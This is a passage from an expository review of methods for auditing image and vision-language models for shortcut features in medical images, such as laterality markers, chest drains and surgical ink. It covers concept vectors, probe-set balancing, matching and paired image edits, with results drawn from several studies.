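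Nicolson and colleagues argue that the second network probably didn't use red, because it recognised all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. This shows that the network didn't need red to recognise a triangle, but it may still have treated red as weak evidence for one. Recolouring the triangles would have tested whether it did.

They also found that a concept's measured influence can depend on the layer. For one class of shapes, the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although the CAVs at every layer identified shapes with at least 93% accuracy. In a melanoma classifier, the influence of "ruler" changed sign in the same way between two layers whose CAVs were almost equally accurate. Complete disagreement across layers was uncommon, but it is a reason to run VCR on several layers. Janizek and colleagues used only the final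 layer for their synthetic tests and chest radiographs.

In the melanoma example, with random images for comparison, CAVs for medical concepts were only 50% to 65% accurate, while those for rulers and dark image borders reached 80% to 90%. An auditor looking for shortcuts can therefore get a much more accurate direction for the ruler than for the disease.

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) propose computing the direction as the average activation of images with the concept minus the average of images without it, instead of using a classifier's weights. Those weights are good for detecting a concept, but they may not point the way activations move when someone adds the concept to an image. To detect a timestamp, for example, a classifier may subtract the activations of neurons that carry unrelated variation, which makes those neurons part of the CAV.

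They tested both kinds of CAV by adding timestamps to skin images, brightening hand radiographs and swapping the parts of cartoon birds. These edits let them compare each CAV with the actual change in activations, and the difference of averages was closer to it at every layer of the network they examined. They designed each bird species so that only one part, such as the wings, identified it, which meant that a network that recognized the species must have been using that part. For two of three network types, the difference of averages gave the identifying part the strongest possible TCAV result for all ten species, while classifier-based CAVs did not.

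But the difference of averages does not solve the hospital's problem. In the two-axis example it points in the direction $(0.8, 1)$, the same direction ridge regression gives with a very large penalty, so the unused marker scores 0.62. Images with the marker also have more opacity on average, and the subtraction does not remove that difference. Pahde and colleagues list separating correlated concepts as future work.

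Ordinary regression handles this case better, but it fails in others. Suppose that the marker is unrelated to disease, and that the second axis responds to the marker plus half of the opacity. Adding a marker to an image moves only the second axis, which the output ignores. To predict the marker, however, the regression has to subtract half of the first axis from the second. Its CAV points along $(-0.5, 1)$, and the marker seems to lower the output. The marker has no effect on the output in either column of this table:

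| How the auditor fits the marker's direction | Marker correlated with opacity, separate axes | Marker unrelated to opacity, overlapping axes |
|---|---|---|
| Regression without a penalty | 0 | −0.45 |
| Difference of averages | 0.62 | 0 |

An auditor of a real network doesn't know which column applies, and the network may well be a mixture of both. Pahde and colleagues could check their directions because they had pairs of images with and without the concept. An auditor with such pairs could skip the CAV and compare the model's outputs directly.

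### Encoding a feature without using it

A network can encode a feature that plays no part in its answer, just as a radiologist can notice the "R" on an image and disregard it. An auditor who uses a linear probe instead of gradients can therefore check whether the activations contain the marker, but not whether the model uses it.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this with photographs of birds in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They trained a network to tell landbirds from waterbirds, using images in which every landbird had a land background and every waterbird a water background. They then tested it on new birds, each pasted onto both backgrounds. The ordinary network relied heavily on the background, and its accuracy was only 51.6% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

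The team then retrained the network with a penalty on the gradient along the background's direction. Accuracy in the worst combination rose to at least 93%, so the background now rarely changed the answer. But a linear detector could still identify the background from the network's activations almost perfectly. An audit based on decoding would have flagged the background both before and after retraining.

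The study of MedCLIP by Pedersen and colleagues has a related limitation. They kept the weights of MedCLIP's image encoder fixed and attached 17 linear probes at different depths. They trained the probes to predict disease, not to detect shortcuts, and then compared the probes' confidence across patient groups. For collapsed lungs in the NIH collection, confidence stayed low until the 13th of the encoder's 16 blocks. It then rose, and among patients without a collapsed lung it rose more for those with a chest drain.

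This pattern fits a shortcut based on drains, which earlier work had found in image classifiers. But the probes learned from the NIH labels, in which drains and collapsed lungs are correlated, so the probes may rely on drains even if MedCLIP does not. The result supports the claim that models built on MedCLIP's encoder can use information about drains, but it does not establish that MedCLIP uses drains when it compares an image with a phrase. The drain labels are also doubtful, because the team checked five images labelled as having no drain and found drains in three.

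A gradient-based score is closer to what an auditor wants than a probe is, because it includes the path from the activations to the answer. Its weakness is that it depends on the chosen direction. Fel and colleagues also found that this choice matters. When they penalised the background direction given by a difference of averages, accuracy in the worst combination was about 90%, compared with about 80% for the direction given by a classifier, even though they fitted both to the same balanced images.

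### How well VCR has done

In the synthetic test without confounding, VCR's scores had an overall correlation of 0.53 with the measured effects. That is far better than chance, but the scores account for only about 28% of the variation in the effects, so the score for an individual feature is a rough guide.

VCR failed in that test on features that involve position, and Janizek and colleagues recommend heatmaps for these. The failure may come from the labelling model, since VCR can only learn a direction for "left" if the concept scores separate objects on the left from objects on the right. Nicolson and colleagues obtained CAVs for stripes on the left or right of an image by choosing example images with stripes in those positions, but their main results come from convolutional networks, whose activations preserve the layout of the image more directly than the single text token that VCR uses.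 In a radiograph, VCR might therefore find a concept like "letter" but probably not "upper left corner".

Concept names can also be misleading. When Janizek and colleagues applied VCR to skin photographs, two of the top concepts were "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (small bleeds under the skin). The images that scored highest for both showed blue or purple ink, which dermatologists use to mark a lesion before a biopsy. The concept "hair" corresponded to images of scalps. For a model that told fish from golf balls, the top 25 fish concepts included "carp" and "freshwater" but also "Suriname", "Nunavut" and "syndicate".

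A person therefore has to look at images and decide what each concept represents. Janizek and colleagues accept this and call VCR a "hypothesis-generation tool". They tested the ink hypothesis by adding coloured dots to images and ran similar tests for scalps and faces.

Janizek and colleagues report no such test for chest radiographs. They asked OpenFlamingo-4B to tell normal from abnormal images, using 200 of each from CheXpert, and "wiring" was among the top concepts associated with "abnormal". The highest-scoring images showed pacemaker wires, heart monitor leads and other devices. They call this "an obvious shortcut", because the devices show that a doctor already suspected illness.

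They may be right, but under these conditions VCR can flag a feature the model doesn't use. Sick patients are more likely to have wires, so wires and signs of disease probably go together in the probe set, and the method fitted thousands of activations to about 200 images at a time. The team selected the highest-scoring images by CLIP's scores, so those images show that CLIP's "wiring" score tracks medical devices, but not that the CAV in OpenFlamingo does. The CAV might partly represent the hazy lungs or awkward posture of a very sick patient. Erasing the wires from some of the radiographs would show whether the model's answer depends on them.

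### Deleting concepts inside the model

An auditor can delete a concept from the activations and let the model finish its computation, instead of measuring the slope along the concept's direction. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, do this with sets of concepts. For each image, they look for the smallest sets whose deletion changes the model's answer and the smallest sets that preserve the answer when all other concepts are deleted.

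Deleting several features together can reveal reliance that deleting them one at a time would miss. Suppose a model reports a collapsed lung if it detects either a chest drain or the visible edge of the lung. In an image with both, the answer would change only if both were deleted, so each would seem unimportant when deleted alone. Deletion also measures the effect of a large change, while a gradient describes only the effect of a very small one. If the model is almost certain of its answer, the gradient of the log-probability can be close to zero even for a feature that the answer depends on.

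Canizales and colleagues get their concept directions from CLIP's text encoder and translate between CLIP and the target model with linear maps fitted to training images. For some images, keeping only the "harbour" concept was enough to preserve the answer "ship". The classifier may have used the harbour as a shortcut, or the "harbour" direction may contain some of what the classifier uses to recognise ships.

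The two-axis example shows how large this problem can be. When an image has a value of 1 for both opacity and the marker, the model's output is 1. If the auditor deletes the marker's true axis, the output stays at 1, which correctly shows that the model doesn't use the marker. If the auditor instead deletes the direction given by the difference of averages, the output falls to 0.12 because this also removes most of the opacity.

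More thorough deletion has the same problem. LEACE, one of the three methods that Canizales and colleagues compare, changes the activations as little as possible while ensuring that no linear formula can predict the concept from them. When opacity and the marker are correlated, opacity alone predicts the marker, so LEACE has to alter opacity too. In the example, it subtracts 0.8 times the marker's value from the opacity value, and the output falls from 1 to 0.2. Canizales and colleagues acknowledge that deleting one concept may in practice change the strength of others.

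Fel and colleagues prove that, for a linear output, the gradient, deletion and several related measures are all zero exactly when the output has no slope along the chosen direction. Changing the measure therefore cannot correct a bad direction. When they studied collapsed lungs in CheXpert, they addressed this by balancing the images used to find the direction for chest drains. They used 600 radiographs, 150 for each combination of drain and disease, so that patients with drains were no more likely to have a collapsed lung than patients without them.

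They then trained a simple classifier on radiographs in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did. Its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of drain and disease was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for a classifier trained on balanced data. Penalising reliance on the drain direction closed most of this gap. The test set had only 25 patients per combination, so the figures are uncertain, but the improvement suggests that the direction captured something the classifier was using. Finding the direction required labels for both the drain and the disease.

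## Changing the probe set to break the correlation

An auditor can balance a probe set much as Fel and colleagues balanced their radiographs for chest drains, but without access to the model's internals. Under the product formula, a marker that the model does not use has zero correlation with its answers once the marker is equally common among sick and well patients. The auditor needs a reliable diagnosis for every image.

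### Comparing images within each diagnosis

An auditor can often start by *stratifying* the images they already have, which means comparing marked with unmarked images separately among patients with pneumonia and among patients without it. Suppose an auditor collects 200 radiographs, 100 from patients with pneumonia and 100 from patients without it, at a hospital where the marker appears on 90% of the first group's images and 10% of the second's. As before, the model uses only opacity and is right 90% of the time in each group.

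| Patients | Marked images | "Pneumonia" answers | Unmarked images | "Pneumonia" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 90 | 81 (90%) | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| No pneumonia | 10 | 1 (10%) | 90 | 9 (10%) |

The model outputs "pneumonia" for 82 of the 100 marked images and 18 of the 100 unmarked ones, but among sick patients alone, or well patients alone, the marked and unmarked rates are equal, so the false alarm disappears. Stratification can also correct a wrong sign. For the earlier model whose pneumonia probability falls by 0.2 when the marker is present, the ordinary comparison gave +0.28, but comparing within either group gives −0.2. Stratification also works for long lists of concepts, because the auditor can calculate each concept's Pearson score separately for sick and well patients.

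However, the result is imprecise, because only 10 sick patients lack the marker and only 10 well patients have it. If the model had missed one more of those 10 sick patients, the marker would have seemed to raise the detection rate by 10 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the effect, averaged over the two groups, extends about 14 points on either side of zero. The auditor therefore can't tell a marker that the model ignores from one that changes its answer on a tenth of images. With a Bonferroni correction for 20,000 concepts, an estimated effect would have to reach about 33 points to be significant.

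*Reweighting* keeps all 200 images but counts the rare ones more heavily. Each of the 10 unmarked sick patients counts nine times as much as each of the 90 marked ones, and among well patients, each marked one counts nine times as much as each unmarked one. In this example, the result equals the average of the two stratified comparisons and has the same uncertainty as that average. The 200 weighted images give about as much precision as 72 images from a balanced set.

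A *balanced design* contains equal numbers of all four combinations of marker and disease. The auditor can cut the 200 images down to 10 of each combination, but this discards 160 images. Collecting 50 of each is much better, although the auditor would have to search about 1,000 radiographs because each rare combination makes up only 5% of images at this hospital.

| Design | Images analysed | 95% interval around zero |
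|---|---|---|
| Stratify or reweight the original set | 200 | ±14 points |
| Keep 10 of each combination | 40 | ±19 points |
| Collect 50 of each combination | 200 | ±8 points |

A probe set balanced for the marker may still leave other features, such as pacemaker wires, strongly correlated with disease. Balancing ten yes-or-no features along with the diagnosis would require images for all 2,048 combinations. A balanced design is therefore best for testing a feature the auditor already suspects.

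*Matching* makes it easier to account for several characteristics. The auditor pairs each marked image with an unmarked one from a patient who has the same diagnosis and is similar in characteristics such as age and symptoms. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues used a related approach on a network that detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.78. They paired the 207 test images that showed fractures with similar images that did not, and repeated the matching with more variables each time.

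| Variables matched | Images | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None (random selection) | 416 | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 405 | 0.76 |
| Also body mass index, pain and recent falls | 416 | 0.67 |
| Also scanner, department and other hospital variables | 411 | 0.52 |

With full matching, the network did no better than chance. Its earlier success must have come largely from signs of who the patients were and how the hospital handled them. Matching on age and sex alone would not have revealed this. The test doesn't identify which of those signs the network used. Badgeley and colleagues also tested another team's fracture model, which first cropped each image to the hip joint. Its AUC stayed at 0.99 after matching, although they had fewer variables to match on.

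### When a combination never occurs

All of these methods need some images of every combination of marker and disease, a condition that statisticians call positivity. If every sick patient has the marker, the auditor can compare marked and unmarked images only among well patients. That comparison could miss a model that ignores the marker in healthy lungs but relies on it when the lungs look hazy. If, in addition, no well patient has the marker, the auditor has no comparison to make, because a model that detects opacity perfectly and a model that uses only the marker would give identical answers on every image. Reweighting can't help, because the missing combinations have no images to weight.

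*Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, a review of causal inference, distinguishes combinations that are missing by chance from those that cannot occur. If the marker appears on 99% of pneumonia patients' images, a sample of 100 pneumonia patients has a 37% chance of including no unmarked image, and collecting more images would solve the problem. More images would not help if every machine used for pneumonia patients added the marker. The auditor could restrict the audit to kinds of patients whose images only sometimes have the marker, but according to the review, the conclusion would then apply only to those patients.

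The Spanish images that Pedersen and colleagues studied come close to this limit. Only 39 images with the "R" marker show a collapsed lung, so a balanced set could contain at most 156 of the 108,086 images. Every image with the marker came from one manufacturer's scanners, so even in that set, comparing images with and without the marker would compare scanners as much as markers.

### Severity within a diagnosis

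Grouping images by diagnosis removes the false alarm only if, within each diagnosis, the signs of illness that the model detects are equally severe in images with and without the marker. Severity may differ if portable machines, which staff use on the sickest patients, have their own style of marker.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 pneumonia patients, half with severe disease and half with mild. The model does not use the marker, and it detects 95% of severe cases and 70% of mild ones.

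| Pneumonia patients | Marked images | Detected | Unmarked images | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 380 (95%) | 100 | 95 (95%) |
| Mild | 100 | 70 (70%) | 400 | 280 (70%) |
| All | 500 | 450 (90%) | 500 | 375 (75%) |

Among pneumonia patients, the model seems to do 15 points better when the marker is present. That gap is more than six standard errors from zero, so it would pass even the Bonferroni threshold for 20,000 concepts. A balanced design would not prevent it, because the marker already appears on exactly half of the pneumonia patients' images, and the gap would remain if the auditor added 1,000 healthy patients, half with the marker. Epidemiologists call this problem *residual confounding*.

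Stratifying by severity as well removes the gap, as the first two rows show, but the auditor needs a good measure of severity, because a rough one removes only part of the gap. *Optimal caliper widths for propensity-score matching* cites an analysis by Cochran and Rubin of matching on a single continuous confounder. Pairing people whose values were within 0.2 standard deviations of each other removed 99% of the bias, while allowing a full standard deviation removed 74%. A radiologist's grade of "mild" or "severe" could leave a lot of variation within each grade.

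Janizek and colleagues avoided this problem in their first synthetic test by balancing the two drawn features against each other. To do the same in a hospital, an auditor would have to balance the marker against opacity itself and anything else the model uses. Auditors rarely know all of those features beforehand, because the audit is meant to find them.

Researchers who study fairness in medical AI already rebalance their test sets, as Glocker and colleagues did. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) uses test-set rebalancing and also compares performance across X-ray views. It argues that performance gaps can then be attributed to the model's behaviour rather than to differences in disease rates. But patients X-rayed in bed are often sicker than those who can stand, and the view often differs between them, so a gap between views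 could still come from how sick the patients are.

### Pooling images from several hospitals

An auditor who can't find enough unmarked images of sick patients at one hospital might look for them at another. Suppose a second hospital has the opposite pattern, with the marker on 10% of sick patients' images and 90% of well patients'. Pooling 200 radiographs from each hospital gives 100 of every combination of marker and disease, so the two are no longer correlated.

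Pooling can also create a correlation, as in the earlier example of a marker found only at Mount Sinai. Balancing the disease rates would eliminate it, but this often means discarding most of the images. *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists collapsed lungs in 9.25% of about 192,000 images from CheXpert and 0.31% of about 100,000 from PadChest. Its balancing method removes healthy images from the collection with the lower disease rate, which would leave only about 3,350 PadChest images.

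Compton and colleagues studied pooling in training data rather than in audits. They divided images into four groups by hospital and diagnosis, and measured each network's accuracy on the group where it did worst. Adding a second hospital's images lowered this accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons, even though the test images came from the same two hospitals. In 45 of those 47 cases, balancing the disease rates improved on simple pooling, which suggests that the link between hospital and disease had caused much of the harm. But pooling isn't always harmful. *CheXclusion* (2020) trained on three collections together and found smaller gaps in detection rates between groups of patients than with any single collection.

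If each hospital had its own marker, a pooled probe set would be unsafe even with equal disease rates. Comparing marked with unmarked images would then mean comparing hospitals, whose images differ in many other ways. Compton and colleagues trained a network that could identify which of four collections a radiograph came from 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, using only a patch of 8 by 8 pixels at the centre of the image. A model could respond to these differences while ignoring the marker.

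### How much the choice of images changes an audit

In an early test from 2022, Ramaswamy and colleagues measured how much explanations depend on the probe set. They audited an image classifier that chose among 365 kinds of scene and took no prompt. They kept the classifier fixed and explained it first with 19,733 images from the ADE20k dataset, then with 10,103 from Pascal. A regression on labelled concepts explained its "hockey arena" predictions by grandstands, goals, ice rinks and scoreboards with ADE20k, and by playthings and roads with Pascal.

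Other methods were also unstable. One method names neurons after the concepts that activate them, and roughly half of 123 neurons got very different names from the two sets (the paper gives the count as both 60 and 69). One neuron was a "pool table" detector according to ADE20k and a "horse" detector according to Pascal. The team also fitted concept activation vectors for 32 concepts on each set. The vectors from both sets detected their concepts well, but the two vectors for each concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, where 1 would mean identical directions.

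Since the classifier never changed, these differences must come from the images, their labels or noise in the fitting. Ramaswamy and colleagues didn't separate these causes, and even two random samples from one collection would have produced somewhat different vectors. They also didn't change any concept in an image to test which explanation was closer to the truth.

*Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2025) studies newer models that answer in words. Researchers often measure gender bias by showing a model photographs of men and women and asking questions such as "Is this person selfish?" The bias score is the share of "yes" answers for men minus the share for women. As with the marker, the photographs of men and women may differ in more than gender.

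The team first checked four standard photograph collections, sampling equal numbers of men and women from each. A classifier that received only a list of the objects in a photograph guessed the person's gender correctly 71% to 81% of the time. With the person blacked out, guesses from the background alone were correct 58% to 66% of the time. Sampling equal numbers of men and women therefore did not make their photographs comparable.

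They then edited the photographs without changing the person's apparent gender and recalculated the bias scores of six models. On the COCO-gender collection, slightly blurring the background changed LLaVA-OneVision-7B's score by 166% of its original value, and masking 10% of the objects changed it by 31%. On the FACET collection, masking objects moved Qwen2-VL-7B from the least biased model to the second most biased. Brightness was only weakly related to gender in most of the collections, and changing it never shifted a model's score by more than 10%.

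Hirota and colleagues conclude that current scores reflect these other features rather than gender bias. Their results show that the scores depend heavily on the images, but the edits do not fully support that conclusion. Blurring might make a model answer "unsure" more often for everyone, which could shrink the gap between men and women even if backgrounds had nothing to do with gender. The percentages also exaggerate small changes, since a gap that grows from 0.01 to 0.03 has changed by 200%, which is why the team excluded scores below 0.005. Across the six models, features that predicted gender better tended to shift the scores more, but the correlation was only 0.31.

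They doubt that anyone can build a fully balanced collection, because nobody has labelled every background and colour that might matter. They recommend publishing each bias score with its average change under such edits. They would trust a gap of 0.05 that changes by 10% over a gap of 0.03 that changes by 50%. But a 50% increase would raise the smaller gap only to 0.045, so the second model could still be less biased.

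## Changing the image to test whether the model uses the marker

An auditor who can't find two comparable images can make a pair by painting over the marker in a radiograph, then ask the model the same question about both versions. The patient, the opacities and the scanner stay the same, so any difference between the outputs is the marker's interventional effect in that image.

The test requires no diagnoses, no labelling model and no access to the target model's internals, so an auditor can run it on a commercial model through an API. But the auditor must already suspect the marker, because the test doesn't identify which features to edit.

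### The paired test and its control

For each image, let $x_i^1$ be the version with the marker and $x_i^0$ the version without it. One of the two is the original. The auditor makes the other by erasing a marker or pasting one in, and then averages the differences:

$$\hat{e} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left(f(x_i^1) - f(x_i^0)\right).$$

Opposite effects can cancel out in this average. Suppose the model answers only yes or no, and adding the marker changes a share $u$ of the answers from no to yes and a share $v$ from yes to no. The average effect is $u - v$, but the share of changed answers is $u + v$. If the marker changes 10% of the answers in each direction, the average effect is zero even though a fifth of the answers depend on the marker. The auditor should report both numbers. If the API returns probabilities, the auditor can compare those too, since the marker could raise the probability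 of pneumonia from 0.6 to 0.9 without changing the answer.

Comparing each image with its edited copy gives much more precise results than comparing different patients, because differences between patients no longer add noise. With the 200 radiographs in the earlier example, stratifying by diagnosis left an uncertainty of ±14 percentage points. If the auditor edits the same 200 images and no answer changes, the 95% upper limit on the share of answers that the edit would change is about 1.5%, because $0.985^{200} \approx 0.05$.

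Editing also works when selecting from existing images cannot. If every image in the probe set has the marker, the correlation between the marker and the output is undefined, but the auditor can still erase the marker. If every sick patient has the marker and no well patient does, the auditor can create the two missing combinations by erasing the marker from sick patients' images and adding it to well patients' images.

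Removing the marker also disturbs the image, and the model may change its answer because of the disturbance rather than the loss of the marker. The auditor therefore needs a control edit of the same size and kind elsewhere in the image. Suppose erasing the marker changes 6% of answers, and erasing an equally large patch from another corner changes 5%. Without the control, the auditor would attribute the full 6% to the marker, when most of those changes probably have nothing to do with it.

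The control patch should cover an area that shows no evidence of disease but isn't already black. A patch over the lungs would remove evidence of disease and change many answers, which could hide a real effect of the marker. A black patch on a black corner would change almost nothing, so it would understate how much patching itself disturbs the model. When the auditor pastes markers in, a good control is a marker of the same size and brightness in another hospital's style. If both markers have the same effect, the model is responding to a bright object in the corner and not to the style associated with disease.

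### A marker that the networks did use

In the best-known test of this kind, the marker mattered. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained one set of convolutional networks to detect COVID-19 as many developers did early in the pandemic, with positive images from one source and negative images from another. The 408 positive radiographs came from scientific publications and websites, and the negative ones came from the same NIH collection that Zech and colleagues used. Any difference between the two sources, including the style of the laterality markers, therefore predicted the label in training.

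The networks lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spanish hospitals. Heatmaps often highlighted the markers, so the team tested whether the networks used them by swapping the markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative radiograph. They measured the change in log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the network's probability of COVID-19. The log-odds fell by 5.63 for the positive image, which divides the odds by about 280. They rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, enough to take a probability from 0.1% to 99.9%.

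As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. They calculated an empirical p-value as $(r+1)/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of random swaps and $r$ is how many of them moved the output further than the marker swap did. The p-value was 0.001 for the positive image, where no random swap lowered the output more than the marker swap did, and 0.005 for the negative image, where only four raised it more.

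This is strong evidence that the network used the marker in these two images. But the p-values come from comparing the marker with other patches in the same pair of radiographs, so they don't show how often a marker would change the diagnosis across many patients. A hospital would want to know that rate, and measuring it requires repeating the swap on a large sample.

DeGrave and colleagues ran a similar test on the position of the shoulders, which tended to appear higher in the positive images. When they moved the shoulders and collarbones of a negative image to its top corners, the predicted log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 6.57, again a larger increase than 996 of 1,000 random patches produced. The networks had learned at least two signs of where an image came from, so erasing every marker would not have made them reliable.

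### Ink dots, faces and scalps

Janizek and colleagues used manual edits to check VCR's findings in vision-language models. They had noticed that OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct became better at classifying lesions on dark skin, and worse on light skin, when the prompt included example images with diagnoses. In VCR's rankings, surgical ink appeared to raise the model's probability of "malignant" in every setting except when the skin was light and the prompt included examples.

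The team had Gemini 3 generate close-up pictures of light and dark skin without lesions. A program then drew four purple dots, each 30 pixels in radius, at random places. The team made ten rotated, shifted or cropped versions of each picture and compared the log-probability of "malignant" with and without the dots. They ran the comparison once with 16 example images in the prompt and once with none.

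The results matched the prediction. The dots raised the log-probability on dark skin with or without examples, but on light skin only without examples. A general reaction to edited images would not obviously produce this pattern, so the result is more convincing than a single before-and-after comparison.

Still, the appendix describes no control dots. The skin had no lesions, so the model may have responded to the four dark, round dots as moles rather than as ink. Brown or green dots of the same size would have helped separate these explanations. The log-probability of "malignant" would also rise if the dots made "malignant" and "benign" more likely in the same proportion. Comparing the two words' probabilities would avoid this problem.

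The team also tested whether OpenFlamingo-4B responds to the part of the body shown, because VCR had ranked concepts such as "neck" and "hair" among those that lowered the probability of malignancy. They placed patches of light skin onto pictures of faces and scalps. The model gave "malignant" a significantly lower probability for both than for plain skin.

These comparisons were between separate sets of pictures, not between each picture and an edited version of it. Pictures of faces also include eyes, hair and different lighting, so the test shows that the model responds to the background as a whole, but not which part of the background matters. In their discussion, Janizek and colleagues write that lesions on faces and scalps got lower predictions than "identical lesions" on plain skin. But according to their appendix, the synthetic pictures contained no lesions, so whether the model would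 miss a real cancer on a scalp remains untested.

### Swapping and masking whole radiographs

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) applied interventions on a much larger scale. They asked eight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest radiographs. Five were vision-language models, two were language models that received only the question, and one was an image classifier, RAD-DINO, that received only the radiograph.

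Their main test keeps the question and replaces the radiograph with another patient's. In a *same-label swap*, the new patient has the same label for the finding the question asks about, so a correct answer should stay the same. In an *opposite-label swap*, the new patient has the opposite label, so a correct answer should change. The *swap specificity premium* is the share of originally correct answers that change under the opposite-label swap, minus the share that change under the same-label swap. It is zero for a model that gives the same answer whatever the image, and 100 percentage points for a model that is always right.

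| System | Answers changed, opposite label | Answers changed, same label | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 59.5% | 17.7% | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6% | 22.3% | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5% | 23.9% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4% | 25.7% | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0% | 13.6% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0 |

(Gemma's premium differs slightly from the subtraction because it includes only questions that the model answered under both swaps.)

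LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes to every question. Mistral's answers changed about as often when the disease label stayed the same as when it changed. A marker audit of either model would show little about how it diagnoses disease, because neither model's answers followed the label. Ordinary accuracy scores can miss this. A language model that was not given the radiographs correctly answered 91.8% of the 452 questions where the finding was always present.

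A high premium shows that the answers depend on something in the radiograph that correlates with the label, but this could be a shortcut. In the hospital marker example, the marker appears on 90% of sick patients' images and 10% of well patients'. A model that used only the marker would change 90% of its correct answers under the opposite-label swap and 10% under the same-label swap, for a premium of 80 points. The model that uses only opacity, and is right 90% of the time, would also have a premium of 80 points.

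Lotfinia and colleagues acknowledge that devices and acquisition features can differ between the swapped radiographs. They repeated the analysis on 680 questions where both replacements had the same view as the original. The premiums of the four systems that followed the label ranged from 16.1 to 33.5, compared with 22.7 to 41.8 on the full set. Part of the original premium may have come from differences in view, although the smaller set also contained a different mix of questions.

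Masking parts of an image comes closer to testing whether the model uses a marker. In 452 cases, the team blacked out the box that radiologists had drawn around the finding. A finding with several boxes counted as several cases, with one box masked in each. As controls, the team blacked out a rectangle of the same size, either in a matched position (usually the mirror image on the other side of the chest) or in the corner farthest from the box. The table gives the share of correct answers that changed.

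| System | Marked finding | Matched position | Far corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 15.3% | 5.6% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 9.6% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 13.5% | 9.8% |
| RAD-DINO | 6.3% | 2.8% | 0.9% |

The measured effect depends on the control. Masking the finding changed an extra 27.9% of MedGemma's answers compared with masking the corner, but only an extra 18.2% compared with masking the mirrored position. The mirrored mask may overcorrect because it can cover disease in the other lung, while the corner mask may correct too little for the disturbance that masking itself causes.

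The corner results matter here because laterality markers often sit in corners. If these models had depended heavily on the masked corner, more than 3% to 10% of their answers should have changed. But the team chose each corner by its distance from the disease, whether or not it contained a marker, so many masks may have missed the marker. The models also received the radiographs at 224 by 224 pixels, which may have left small letters hard to read. The finding was present in all 452 cases, so the test could detect a corner feature only if it had supported a "yes" answer.

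Two of the study's radiologists read 100 of the 452 cases with and without masks. With the corner masked, one radiologist changed 4.7% of their correct answers and the other changed none. The three vision-language models in the table changed between 4.8% and 5.5% of theirs on the same set. The radiologist who changed some answers presumably wasn't diagnosing disease from the corner. The radiologists read the different versions in separate sessions, so some of the changes probably reflect ordinary inconsistency between readings.

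The models were more consistent when the image stayed the same. Some findings had several boxes, so in 88 cases the team asked the same question about the same radiograph at least twice. Every vision-language model repeated its answer each time, except Gemma in one case. The team had set the models to give their most likely answer rather than sample at random. An auditor who can't control this setting should query the unedited image several times to measure how often the answer changes anyway.

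An auditor could adapt the design to markers by masking the marker and, as a control, masking a patch of the same size in a corner with no marker. Lotfinia and colleagues estimate that their full set of swaps and masks requires a few thousand extra queries per system.

*Your other Left!* (2025) placed letters, numbers or coloured dots on CT slices to help vision-language models determine where organs lie relative to each other. GPT-4o and Pixtral did slightly better with letters or numbers, so a small inserted symbol can influence these models' answers. The study did not test whether the models use a marker as a sign of disease.

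*MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) expanded 240 chest X-ray cases into 2,522 versions by adding reliable or misleading context, such as text, an earlier X-ray or an overlay on the image. Among the answers that switched, 74.6% matched the misleading label when the context was text and 17.6% when it was visual. This is another reason to record which way answers change as well as how many change. However, the figure for visual context is not specific to laterality markers.

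### Letting software choose and make the edits

Manual edits take time, and the auditor has to decide what to edit. *OCCAM* (Russo, Carnemolla et al., 2026) automates both steps. A multimodal model, Gemma 3, lists the concepts it detects in each image. A second model, SAM3, finds the pixels that belong to each concept, and a third, LaMa, removes them and fills the gap to match the surroundings. OCCAM then runs the target model on the edited image and records how much its confidence in the original answer falls.

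Such a system could in principle list "letter R", erase it from every radiograph and measure the effect, even if no one had suspected the marker. It needs only the target model's output scores. Russo and colleagues tested it on everyday images, using image classifiers and CLIP-type models rather than models that answer in words. On radiographs, its success would depend on whether Gemma lists such a small marker and whether SAM3 can find it.

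OCCAM's average drop percentage could also raise false alarms, because it counts every fall in confidence but treats every rise as zero. Suppose the model ignores a concept, and removing it moves the confidence up or down at random with a standard deviation of 5%. The true average effect is zero, but the average drop would be about 2%. The plain difference in confidence, which OCCAM also records, avoids this bias.

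The size of the removed region also matters. In an example with macaws, removing "parrot", "macaw" or "plumage" caused very large drops in confidence, while removing "beak" or "eye" caused small ones. The explanation OCCAM generated from these figures suggests that the classifier relies mainly on high-level cues rather than the shape of the beak and eye. But the region for "parrot" presumably covers the whole bird, including its beak. Removing regions of the same size for each concept would make the comparison fairer.

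Editing software designed for radiographs can also remove the signs of a disease from an image. In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) used three collections of chest X-rays in which radiologists had marked the location of each finding. They asked six vision-language models whether the finding was present. For every correct answer, they used a generative editor called RadEdit to redraw the marked region without the finding and, as a control, to redraw everything outside that region. An answer passed if it changed when the finding was removed and stayed the same after two versions of the control.

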